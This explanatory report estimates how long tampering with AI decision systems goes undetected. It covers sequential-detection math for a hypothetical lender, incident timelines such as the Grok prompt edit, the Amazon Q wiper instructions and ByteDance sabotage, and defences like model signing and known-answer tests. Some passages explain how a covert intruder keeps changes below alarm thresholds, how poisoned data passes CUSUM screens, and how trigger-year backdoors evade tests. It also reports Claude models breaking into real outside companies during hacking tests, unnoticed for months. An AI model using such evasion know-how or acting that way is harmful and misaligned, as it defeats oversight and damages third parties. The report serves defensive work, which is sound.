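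Lenders have long estimated how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of a US manual for bank examiners, explains that lending to everyone just to improve the model would cost too much. A typical development sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, and the bank assumes which of the refused applicants would have been good or bad. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik tested one such assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

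Researchers have also used disagreement between decision-makers to estimate what refused applicants would have done. If one loan officer refuses applicants whom another would accept, the second officer's customers give some idea of whether those applicants would have repaid. This evidence isn't available when one model makes every decision.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, hiring and child welfare. If a model doesn't send a patient for a test, there is no test result, although the illness may become apparent later. Some refusals are noticed quickly, though. A customer whose card is wrongly blocked in a shop is likely to call the bank that day.

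Retraining can make wrongful refusals harder to reverse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) proposes a form of reject inference called self-learning, in which a model's own predictions help to label refused applicants for later training. If a corrupted model rates self-employed people as bad risks, it will label those it refuses as likely defaulters, and the next model will treat those labels as evidence. Correcting the records the intruder edited would leave the new labels in place. Even without inferred labels, the refused group stops producing repayment records, so the new training data contains little to contradict the error.

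Wrongful approvals are more likely to be corrected, because the borrowers default and the defaults enter the training data. But with monthly retraining and an outcome delay of at least 90 days, the lender retrains its model about three times before the first of those defaults can affect it.

### Counting the cases needed

Even when the outcomes of decisions are known, someone has to notice that too many are bad. If 5% of the lender's approvals normally go wrong, 1,000 approvals a day will produce about 50 errors on average, but on most days chance puts the count between 36 and 64. A rise in the average to 55 can't be detected from one day's figures.

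Statisticians use sequential change detection to spot such a rise as early as possible. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a standard method called Page's CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". CUSUM keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed. Each error raises the score and each correct decision lowers it slightly, but never below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

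The size of each step depends on the error rate before the change, p0, and the error rate after it, p1, both written as fractions. An error adds ln(p1/p0) to the score, where ln is the natural logarithm. A correct decision adds ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)), which is negative because correct decisions become less common after the change.

For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, p0 is 0.05 and p1 is 0.055. Each error adds about 0.0953 and each correct decision takes away about 0.0053. While the true error rate is 5%, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions and the score keeps falling back to zero. Once it is 5.5%, the score tends to climb. The average climb per case is

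D = p1·ln(p1/p0) + (1−p1)·ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)).

The first term is the chance of an error multiplied by the evidence an error adds, and the second is the chance of a correct decision multiplied by the evidence a correct decision adds. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is therefore the average evidence per case. For the lender it is about 0.000255.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the lender will accept. Let A be the average number of cases between false alarms. A score of ln(A) means that the recent run of cases is A times as probable under the higher error rate as under the normal one, and innocent data rarely produces such a run. Dividing the threshold by the average climb gives the number of cases needed after the change:

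cases needed ≈ ln(A) ÷ D.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of worst-case detection delay, in 1971. Lorden showed that, as false alarms become very rare, this ratio is the shortest worst-case average delay possible, and that Page's CUSUM achieves it.

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements whose average shifts slightly after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 measurements after the shift. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have made it react faster, but it also caused a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

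### The lender's delay

If 30% of the lender's 20 corrupted approvals a day default instead of the usual 5%, defaults rise from 50 to 55 a day, or from 5% to 5.5% of all approvals. The lender will accept one false alarm every 1,000 days.

If it waits for the outcome of every loan, 1,000 days correspond to a million cases. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 0.000255 gives about 54,000 cases, or 54 days of lending. The outcome of the last of those loans is known 90 days later, so the alarm comes about 144 days after the first corrupted decision. With a 12-month outcome period, it would come after about 419 days.

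The lender could avoid the outcome delay by having auditors re-decide 50 randomly chosen files a day. With only 50,000 cases between false alarms, the threshold falls to about 10.8. But if the share of files in which auditors find errors rises from 5% to 5.5%, they still need about 42,400 files to detect the increase, which takes about 848 days.

When the change is larger, the audit detects it sooner than the outcomes do. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, D is about 0.0207, and the auditors need about 524 files, which takes about 11 days. The full set of outcomes would supply enough cases in less than a day, but the lender would have to wait 90 days to see them.

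For small changes, D is close to (p1−p0)² ÷ (2·p0·(1−p0)). Because the difference in error rates is squared, halving the share of corrupted decisions means the lender needs about four times as many cases to detect the change. The audit takes about 57 days to detect an increase of two errors per 100 decisions, 218 days for an increase of one and 848 days for an increase of 0.5. An attacker who targets a small group therefore goes unnoticed for much longer if the lender tracks only its overall error rate. Tracking each customer group separately can reduce some of this extra delay.

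The length of the audit also depends on what counts as an error. The calculation above assumes that the auditors' findings rise by only half a point. If they recognised all 20 corrupted approvals as wrong, whether or not the borrowers would default, the rise would be about two points and the audit would take roughly 57 days.

### How exact the estimate is

The 848-day figure is odd because the audit alarm is supposed to go off by mistake every 1,000 days, so a real problem would barely speed it up. The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate when the time between false alarms is far longer than the time needed to detect the change. A slight change and a small audit don't meet that condition.

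*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves more accurate formulas for slight changes. When the two error rates are very close, the score moves in tiny steps and nearly always returns to zero. A threshold of ln(A) would then give a false alarm only about once in 11,000 years, far less often than the lender's target of once every 1,000 days. The lender can lower the threshold from 13.8 to about 5.5 for the full outcomes, or from 10.8 to about 2.8 for the audit, and still meet that target.

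With the lower thresholds, the 54 days fall to about 18 and the 848 days to about 145. Adding the 90-day outcome delay to the 18 days gives 108. The table compares both formulas and includes the outcome delay in the columns for full outcomes.

| Rise in error rate from 5% | All outcomes, simple formula | Audit of 50 files a day, simple formula | All outcomes, refined formula | Audit of 50 files a day, refined formula |
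|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 144 days | 848 days | 108 days | 145 days |
| 1 point | 104 days | 218 days | 96 days | 60 days |
| 2 points | 94 days | 57 days | 92 days | 22 days |
| 5 points | 91 days | 11 days | 90 days | 6 days |

A rougher check supports the shorter figures. If the normal error rate is 5%, the measured rate in a month of 30,000 loans falls between about 4.8% and 5.2% nine times out of ten, so 5.5% would stand out as soon as the outcomes were known. With only 1,500 audited files in a month, that range widens to about 4.1% to 5.9%, and 5.5% would look normal.

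The simple formula is still useful for a cautious first estimate, because it needs only a calculator and overestimates the audit's length when the change is slight. The inverse-square rule is rough, though. Under the refined formula, cutting the rise from one point to half a point lengthens the audit by a factor of about 2.4, compared with four under the inverse-square rule.

Ramtin and colleagues focus on an intruder who knows how the alarm works and deliberately keeps the change small. Such an intruder would escape detection by the lender's audit for about 460 days on average by limiting the increase in the error rate to about 0.14 percentage points, or between one and two bad loans a day. At that level, the alarm goes off almost as much by chance as because of the evidence.

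They also show that the total damage can be greatest near the point where the change becomes practically undetectable. For the lender, if the audit were the only check, 50 extra bad loans a day for six days would total about 300, while five a day for 145 days would total about 725.

### What the estimate takes for granted

Both formulas require the lender to know the size of the change in advance, since p1 determines how much each case adds to the score. In practice the lender has to guess, and a bad guess can disable the alarm. If the lender sets CUSUM to detect a jump to 10%, the score drifts downward at any true error rate below about 7.2%. A rise to 5.5% would then set off the alarm only if an unusual number of errors happened to fall close together. The lender can run several versions at once, each tuned to a different size of change, but this means more false alarms or higher thresholds.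 *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) describes a method that needs only an upper limit on the normal average, not exact knowledge of the data before and after the change.

The formula also requires the cases to be independent, and loans often aren't. When a factory closes, 40 of its workers may default in the same month, which the formula counts as 40 separate pieces of evidence that the model has gone wrong. A lender that ignores this will get more false alarms than it planned for. If it raises the threshold to compensate, it will take longer to detect real corruption.

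A monitoring score may also use only part of the available evidence, which delays detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this effect in a related task, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, but the best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught and missed more than two thirds of all cases. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the data. This problem is much smaller for a lender with a plain list of right and wrong decisions than for a company that monitors a chatbot's free text for signs of trouble.

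Attackers can also design poisoned data to avoid setting off an alarm. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, did this in simulated control tasks, where their poisoned training data passed a CUSUM-style screen. They tested only defences that had not adapted to the attack.

### Reviewers who defer to the system

The formulas also assume that someone labels each case correctly. In an audit, that depends on people willing to disagree with the model. They may instead accept its answers too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

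A reviewer who sees the model's decision first has good reason to accept it on any single file, because the model was right 95% of the time before the attack and is still right 94.5% of the time after it. Overruling the model may also require a written explanation, while agreeing with it takes one click. Experience won't make reviewers more suspicious either. A reviewer who checks 50 files a day sees an extra error about once every four days, mixed in with two or three ordinary errors a day.

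Deference lengthens the delay even when auditors catch many of the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that they let half of the errors pass. The error rate they record then rises from 2.5% to 2.75%, and the simple formula gives about 1,740 days instead of 848. If they catch the model's ordinary mistakes but accept the corrupted approvals, which may look plausible, the recorded rate doesn't rise, and this kind of auditing will never find the problem.

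For this reason, the auditors in the example re-decide each file without seeing the model's answer. This takes longer than approving or rejecting a recommendation, which is one reason an audit might cover only 50 files out of 1,000. Where bank staff do see the model's score and can overrule it, the FDIC expects managers to review how these overrides turn out. A low override rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that staff have stopped questioning it.

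### Telling tampering from drift

An alarm shows that the error rate has probably risen, but not why. Fair4All Finance treats some decline in a credit model's performance as normal, so a lender that sees defaults rise from 5% to 5.5% will have innocent explanations, and one of them will usually be right.

Reporting and meeting schedules can add to the delay. Lenders usually produce monitoring reports once a month, according to Fair4All Finance, and a committee may assess them only once a quarter. An alarm raised just after a meeting could therefore go unreviewed for three months. Adding that to the 144 days gives about 234 days. The similarity to the 247-day average breach lifecycle in IBM's survey is mostly coincidental, because IBM's average covers many kinds of breaches and includes the time to contain them. Solozobov estimates that confirming a suspected problem from outcomes can take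 six months or longer, partly because regulated firms have to test and approve any change to their software.

Lenders can hide the cause of rising losses by adjusting the cut-off score, the lowest score at which they will lend. The FDIC describes this as one of the most common and often the easiest responses to a model that is losing accuracy. If a lender raises its cut-off until defaults return to 5%, it will refuse some honest borrowers near the line, and the business it loses won't be recorded as an error. The default rate will no longer trigger an alarm, but the model will still overrate the people the intruder chose, and those with high enough scores will still get their loans.

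## How long discovery took in recorded cases

In the recorded cases with usable dates, discovery took from less than a day to almost two years. The longest delay involved no attacker. The three deliberate alterations described below were all discovered within about three months, two of them within a week.

Organisations usually publish the day a fault began and the day they fixed it, but rarely the day they recognised it. Most of the counts below therefore run from the alteration to the repair, and are somewhat longer than the time it took to detect the problem. Where tampering never produced a corrupted decision, the count covers only how long the alteration went unnoticed.

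### Deliberate alterations

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that publicly replies to users of the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics.

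Users noticed at once when someone changed xAI's prompt without going through the company's required review. xAI confirmed the cause the next day and said it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had already blamed an unauthorised edit for biased answers in February, The Decoder (2025) reported.

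The tampering with Grok was easy to spot because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African politics, it would have produced far fewer odd replies, and readers might have attributed them to the model's training.

The tampering with Amazon Q, a coding assistant, was better hidden. One version of Q is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public repository. *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, by the security company Zenity, traces the events using public logs. On July 13, 2025, an outsider added a file with instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Twenty minutes later, the same person changed the script that packages the extension to include this file.

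The altered script fetched the file only when Amazon built the version for release, so Amazon's test builds never contained it. The outsider had also given the change the same description as a legitimate one. Amazon released the extension with the malicious code on July 17. About 27 hours later a developer removed the change to the script, and Amazon published a clean version early on July 19. The alteration had lasted five days and was in a public release for one of them.

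AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, initially credited outside security researchers with reporting the problem, described the change as attempted, and said it had not affected end users. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension but had failed to run because of a syntax error. AWSInsider (2025) quotes the company as saying that it found the responsible change through "a deeper forensic analysis". Customers who had installed the affected version could have read about it on July 23, when 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, four days after the clean version was released.

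The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". A hacker who wants publicity has less reason to hide than a thief, so this case is a poor guide to how long a thief would go unnoticed. Discovery within five days also depended on researchers reading a public repository, which most companies' AI systems don't have.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took longer to deal with an insider. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. Because the company gave only the months, the dismissal could have come anywhere from 32 to 91 days after the first tampering. Managers presumably knew before then, so discovery may have come much sooner.

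The sabotage became public in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media and ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern (Fortune, 2024). The South China Morning Post reported rumours of significant damage to the company's large language model. ByteDance says the intern disrupted one research project and no official ones, though it has sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. If ByteDance's account is right, no customer received a corrupted decision. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, which may have made the tampering harder to notice.

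### Faults in AI services

Accidents are documented in more detail than attacks, because a company that breaks its own product can say exactly what it changed and when. Accidents are a useful comparison because a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether a bug or an intruder caused it.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, which covers three faults that made the company's Claude models give worse answers that summer. On August 5, a routing error began sending only 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users started reporting problems that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints.

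On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. Complaints jumped the same day, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. The company confirmed the problem to users on September 9 in a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025).

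The timing fits the inverse-square rule for detecting a rise in errors. If misrouted requests produced bad answers at a constant rate, the rise in bad answers grew 20-fold between August 5 and August 31, so detecting it would take about 1/400 as many cases. If the traffic change had not increased the share of misrouted requests from 0.8%, the fault might have gone on much longer.

The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. As a result, the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

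Another fault, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. These errors were easy to spot, but Anthropic did not reverse the change that caused them until September 2, eight days later.

At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround from December 2024 that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in software for one type of chip. The bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for the model Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but not for Opus 3 until September 12, after noticing users' complaints about that model too.

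Anthropic runs standard tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but none of them caught these faults in time. It gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so it was harder to find examples of the problem. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the jump to the traffic change made that day.

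Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but the next spring it had to explain another set of faults, in its coding agent, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users who reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could immediately rule out a problem in the systems that run the models, but its tests and its employees' own use of the product did not at first reproduce the problems users described.

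One cause was Anthropic's decision on March 4, 2026, to lower the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers. Anthropic told users about the change in the product, and reversed it on April 7 after complaints.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The change was supposed to discard Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept working without its reasons for earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after the release.

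The last change most closely resembles an intruder's edit to a system prompt. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic wrote the instruction and knew when it was added, but still needed a special investigation to find the harm. A company that didn't know its prompt had changed would first have to think of checking the prompt.

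Customers were the main source of warning in both episodes. Claude Code's customers are unusually good at giving warning because many are programmers who use the product all day and can see when code doesn't work. Someone who asks an insurer's assistant about a deadline once a year has nothing to compare the answer with.

### Wrong fraud findings in Michigan

People who receive a wrong decision may also complain without result. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that could decide without any human check that someone had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than a learned model. Under those rules, for example, failing to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). People found guilty had to repay the money plus a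 penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS often lacked the records it needed. A Detroit Free Press investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that some data had not transferred properly from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. The system also couldn't read documents that claimants had faxed and staff had scanned into a separate archive, so claimants could be accused of hiding information they had honestly reported.

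Judges who heard appeals saw the problem early, because claimants brought the missing records with them. On April 29, 2014, 210 days after MiDAS started, a judge threw out the case against a landscaping worker and attributed the fraud finding to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July another judge blamed the system's inability to read the information claimants had supplied. In a report that May, a contractor mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency but mentioned that source documents were often no longer available for cases moved from the old system.

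According to the newspaper, the agency let MiDAS continue without human checks until August 7, 2015, 675 days after it began. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal court order, gives the date as August 28. Either date was more than 15 months after the April 2014 ruling, and a lawyer for the claimants said "the drumbeat was loud" by then.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December that MiDAS had made 53,633 automatic fraud findings, and that a state review found 93% of those it checked were wrong. The review covered 22,427 cases, and at least 20,000 people had been wrongly accused, according to the Associated Press (2017). If the findings were spread evenly over the period, about 37,000 came after the April 2014 ruling.

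An auditor could have detected an error rate this high by checking ten findings picked at random, since on average about nine would have been wrong. But the auditor would have had to ask the claimants for their records, because a check that used only the data in MiDAS would have repeated the mistake. An intruder who deletes or edits records creates the same difficulty for anyone who later audits decisions against those records.

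The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) traces the delay in clearing one wrongly accused claimant. On December 3, 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The office that arranges hearings sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. On September 30, 2015, after 301 days, the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

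The agency ruled against Teddy Broe in July 2014, but he didn't know because it sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He appealed in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as too late. It reversed the ruling on November 4, 2015, 477 days after making it.

Appeals were another sign of trouble, though an ambiguous one. According to a state audit, the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). But the backlog had started to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS existed, so officials could blame something else. Judges also ruled on one person's case at a time, and a successful appeal didn't help anyone else.

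Even after the errors were public, the agency would not confirm their cause. When the Free Press asked in 2017, officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the imported data. A court gave final approval to a class settlement in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than ten years after MiDAS began.

### Break-ins at Anthropic and by its models

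An ordinary intrusion can set off alarms that a wrong decision doesn't. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, had got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party software. They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages, but not model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

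According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic says its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic says only "some", so it's unclear how much the monitoring missed. Cathedral intended to report what it found, so the case doesn't show how long a spy could have stayed. The monitoring had something definite to detect, such as an outsider opening files, whereas the fraud findings in Michigan came from the agency's own system doing its normal work.

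Monitoring did not catch break-ins by Anthropic's own models earlier that year. The company gives its models practice targets to test how well they can hack. In three tests, a model reached real systems on the internet and broke into an outside company while assuming that it was still in a simulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reported that the break-ins went undetected at the time.

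The earliest of Claude's three break-ins at companies took place in April 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. It had held evidence of the first one for about three months. It told the affected companies on July 27. Nobody had altered the models, so these were not corrupted decisions.

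### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days from the start of each problem to the date in the fourth column. It leaves out the change to Claude Code's default reasoning because Anthropic announced it at the time.

| Case | Start | First sign | Confirmed or corrected | Who noticed | What hid it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt (deliberate) | May 14, 2025 | Odd replies the same day | May 15, 2025, company statement | Users of X | Change bypassed review | 1 |
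| Amazon Q's code (deliberate) | July 13, 2025 | Researchers' report, undated | July 18, 2025, code removed | Security researchers | Absent from test builds, with a copied description | 5 |
| ByteDance training project (alleged sabotage) | June 2024 | Not given | August 2024, dismissal | Not given | Insider's access | 32–91 |
| Claude routing fault | August 5, 2025 | Complaints in early August | September 4, 2025, fix | Users | Few requests affected at first | 30 |
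| Claude stray characters | August 25, 2025 | Not dated separately | September 2, 2025, change reversed | Not given | Small share of answers affected | 8 |
| Claude word-selection fault | August 25 or 26, 2025 | Not dated separately | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | Came and went unpredictably | 9–18 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Complaints, undated | April 10, 2026, fix | Users | Unrelated experiments | 15 |
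| Claude Code's length limit | April 16, 2026 | Drop in a broader test, undated | April 20, 2026, line removed | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | Earlier tests found no loss | 4 |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 1, 2013 | Judge's ruling, April 29, 2014 | August 7, 2015, human checks required | Claimants and judges | Missing records, appeals decided singly | 675 |
| Break-ins by Claude in tests | April 2026 | Review of records, July 23, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Nobody had reviewed the records | 85–114 |
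| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic | Not given | Monitoring alert | Access cut the same day | Anthropic, then Cathedral | Entry through third-party software | Unknown |

These cases are too few and too different for an average to be meaningful. The list also includes only cases that somebody found, which biases it toward short delays. Suppose that tampering began in 100 AI systems a year from January 2025, and that organisations discovered half the cases after one month and the other half after 30 months. A list compiled in December 2026 would contain nearly 100 quick cases and no slow ones, because the earliest slow case would not be discovered until July 2027. Some cases, such as a note planted in one person's assistant, might never appear on such a list.

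Attacks may take more or less time to discover than accidents. An attacker can design an alteration to pass the victim's tests, as the outsider did with Amazon Q, while a bug passes them only by chance. But an intruder may leave an unfamiliar login that alerts the company, and a company that causes its own fault gets no such warning. The companies in the table also had millions of users or an appeals system, and the invented lender has neither.

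The table includes no backdoor in a commercial decision model, the kind of attack that worries lenders most. In February 2026, *Outsourced Intelligence* reported that no publicly confirmed case was known, and the deliberate cases above are consistent with that. ByteDance's intern allegedly disrupted a research project, someone at xAI edited a chatbot's prompt, and the Amazon Q hacker changed the code around a model. But the statement covers only backdoors in models, and Amazon had shipped a commercial AI product containing an attacker's instructions seven months earlier.

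The statement describes the situation in February 2026, and the few incidents published since then can't establish that it still holds. A continued lack of reported cases wouldn't prove much either. Besides limited visibility, the commentary notes that it is hard to prove someone intended a failure, and Michigan's officials would not confirm the cause of MiDAS's errors even after a review of 22,427 cases. The commentary also cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that kept access to American infrastructure for up to five years, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. If a similarly patient group had planted a backdoor in a lender's model in 2025, the group might not have used it yet.

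## Checks that find corruption sooner

The hypothetical lender would need about 144 days to find its corrupted approvals by waiting for defaults, and as many as 848 days by auditing 50 files a day. Some other checks give a result within minutes. Each detects only certain kinds of alteration, so an organisation needs several. It can run the easiest ones before a model makes any decisions.

### Signatures and change logs

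A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since someone signed it. The signer computes the fingerprint of every file in a model's folder, lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature, recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the list. An intruder who alters a file can't hide the change by listing a new fingerprint, because they would need the secret key to sign the new list.

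*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presents a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA uses the format to sign each version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature at every later step, such as when someone uploads the model to a public hub or chooses it for deployment. A signature helps detect corruption only if someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers do sign models, but checking the signature when a server downloads one is still a manual job.

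Signing only a model's weights also leaves its other files unprotected. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) works through the templates and settings files that accompany a model, without altering the signed weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. Public model hubs rarely do this because developers treat templates as files that anyone may edit.

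The same idea works for text. A program can compare the live system prompt with the last approved version every few minutes, which would have exposed the edit to Grok's prompt soon after 3:15 a.m. Stored documents and agents' notes change too often for a fixed signature to be practical, but a log of who added or edited each one lets a reviewer check only the changes.

None of these checks helps if the material was already corrupted when someone signed it. The model that the lender retrained on the edited repayment records would get a valid signature. Amazon itself built and released the altered version of Q, so a signature applied at release would have covered the hacker's instructions too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods have no efficient way to tie a model's signature to the data it learned from.

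Some proposals would narrow that gap. The Coalition for Secure AI sets out levels of signing. The first covers the model file alone, the next also links the model to the components it came from, and the last adds signed statements that software can check against a company's policies. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual's proposal and not a standard, would also have organisations sign their training data and every output. With such records, the lender could look up which version of the repayment table each model had learned from, but it would still have to discover that the version was wrong.

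### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test is a fixed set of cases with agreed correct outputs, which the organisation runs again after every change to the system. The test may take only minutes, so the delay in finding corruption depends mostly on how often someone repeats it.

Suppose a fault affects a share s of all cases, and the test contains n cases picked at random. Each case misses the fault with probability 1−s, so all of them miss it with probability (1−s)^n. The chance that at least one case hits the fault is therefore

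1 − (1−s)^n.

If a fault affects a share s of cases, a test needs about 3/s cases to have a 95% chance of hitting it. For an s of 0.5%, that is 600 cases. The lender's corrupted model wrongly approves 20 of about 2,000 applicants a day, or 1%, so about 300 cases would be enough.

A test can trigger a fault without revealing it. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so about five of 600 independent test requests would have gone to the wrong servers. The test would have revealed the error only if those five answers were noticeably worse.

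Random cases are also a poor way to find a fault that affects few questions. If the false flood-claim deadline in the insurer's retrieval store affects one question in 5,000, a random test needs about 15,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding it. The insurer would do better to write one question for each fact that would be expensive to get wrong. That test would find the false deadline on its first run, provided someone thought to include the deadline for flood claims.

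A test of any size can miss a backdoor if none of its cases contains the trigger. The agents in *SilentCall* (2026) had a backdoor that depended on the year given in the system message. On otherwise identical requests, the six poisoned versions misbehaved at least 99.6% of the time with the trigger year. Without it, they misbehaved at most 0.6% of the time and were about as accurate as agents trained on clean data. A company could approve such an agent in December and see it start to misbehave on the first of January. Repeating the test with future dates is easy, but nobody can list every name, phrase or folder path that an attacker might choose.

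Legitimate retraining also changes outputs. Suppose it changes the lender's decision in 1% of cases. Of 600 test cases, about six would change because of the legitimate retraining and another six because of the edited records, and someone would have to examine all 12. If half of them involved self-employed people from one region, the reviewer would have a useful clue. Results are easier to interpret after a change that should not affect decisions, such as a new greeting in a chatbot's prompt, because any different answer then needs an explanation. However, language models often vary their answers from one run to the next, so the tester may have to ask each question several times.

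### Monitoring by group

An attack that barely changes the lender's overall error rate can be obvious in the error rate of the group it targets. In the original example, the corruption causes five extra defaults among 1,000 loans a day. Suppose that all five occur in a group that receives only 10 of those loans. This attack is more concentrated than the original, which corrupts 20 approvals a day. The group's defaults rise from 0.5 to 5.5 a day, so its error rate rises from 5% to 55%, while the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

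The lender doesn't know in advance which group an intruder will choose, so it divides all its borrowers into 100 groups of this size and runs a separate CUSUM score for each. To keep the overall limit at one false alarm every 1,000 days, each group can have only one every 100,000 days, which is a million cases at 10 loans a day. The threshold is therefore still about 13.8. But the average evidence per case is now 0.98 instead of 0.000255, so the alarm sounds after about 14 cases from the affected group. That takes 1.4 days, compared with 54 days when the lender tracks only its overall rate.

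The lender still has to wait 90 days for the outcomes, so the total falls only from 144 days to about 91. Audits speed up far more because they don't depend on outcomes. Fifty randomly chosen files a day include, on average, one from the affected group every two days. The auditors need about 11 files from that group, which takes 22 days instead of 848. With so few cases, chance could easily lengthen or shorten that time by half.

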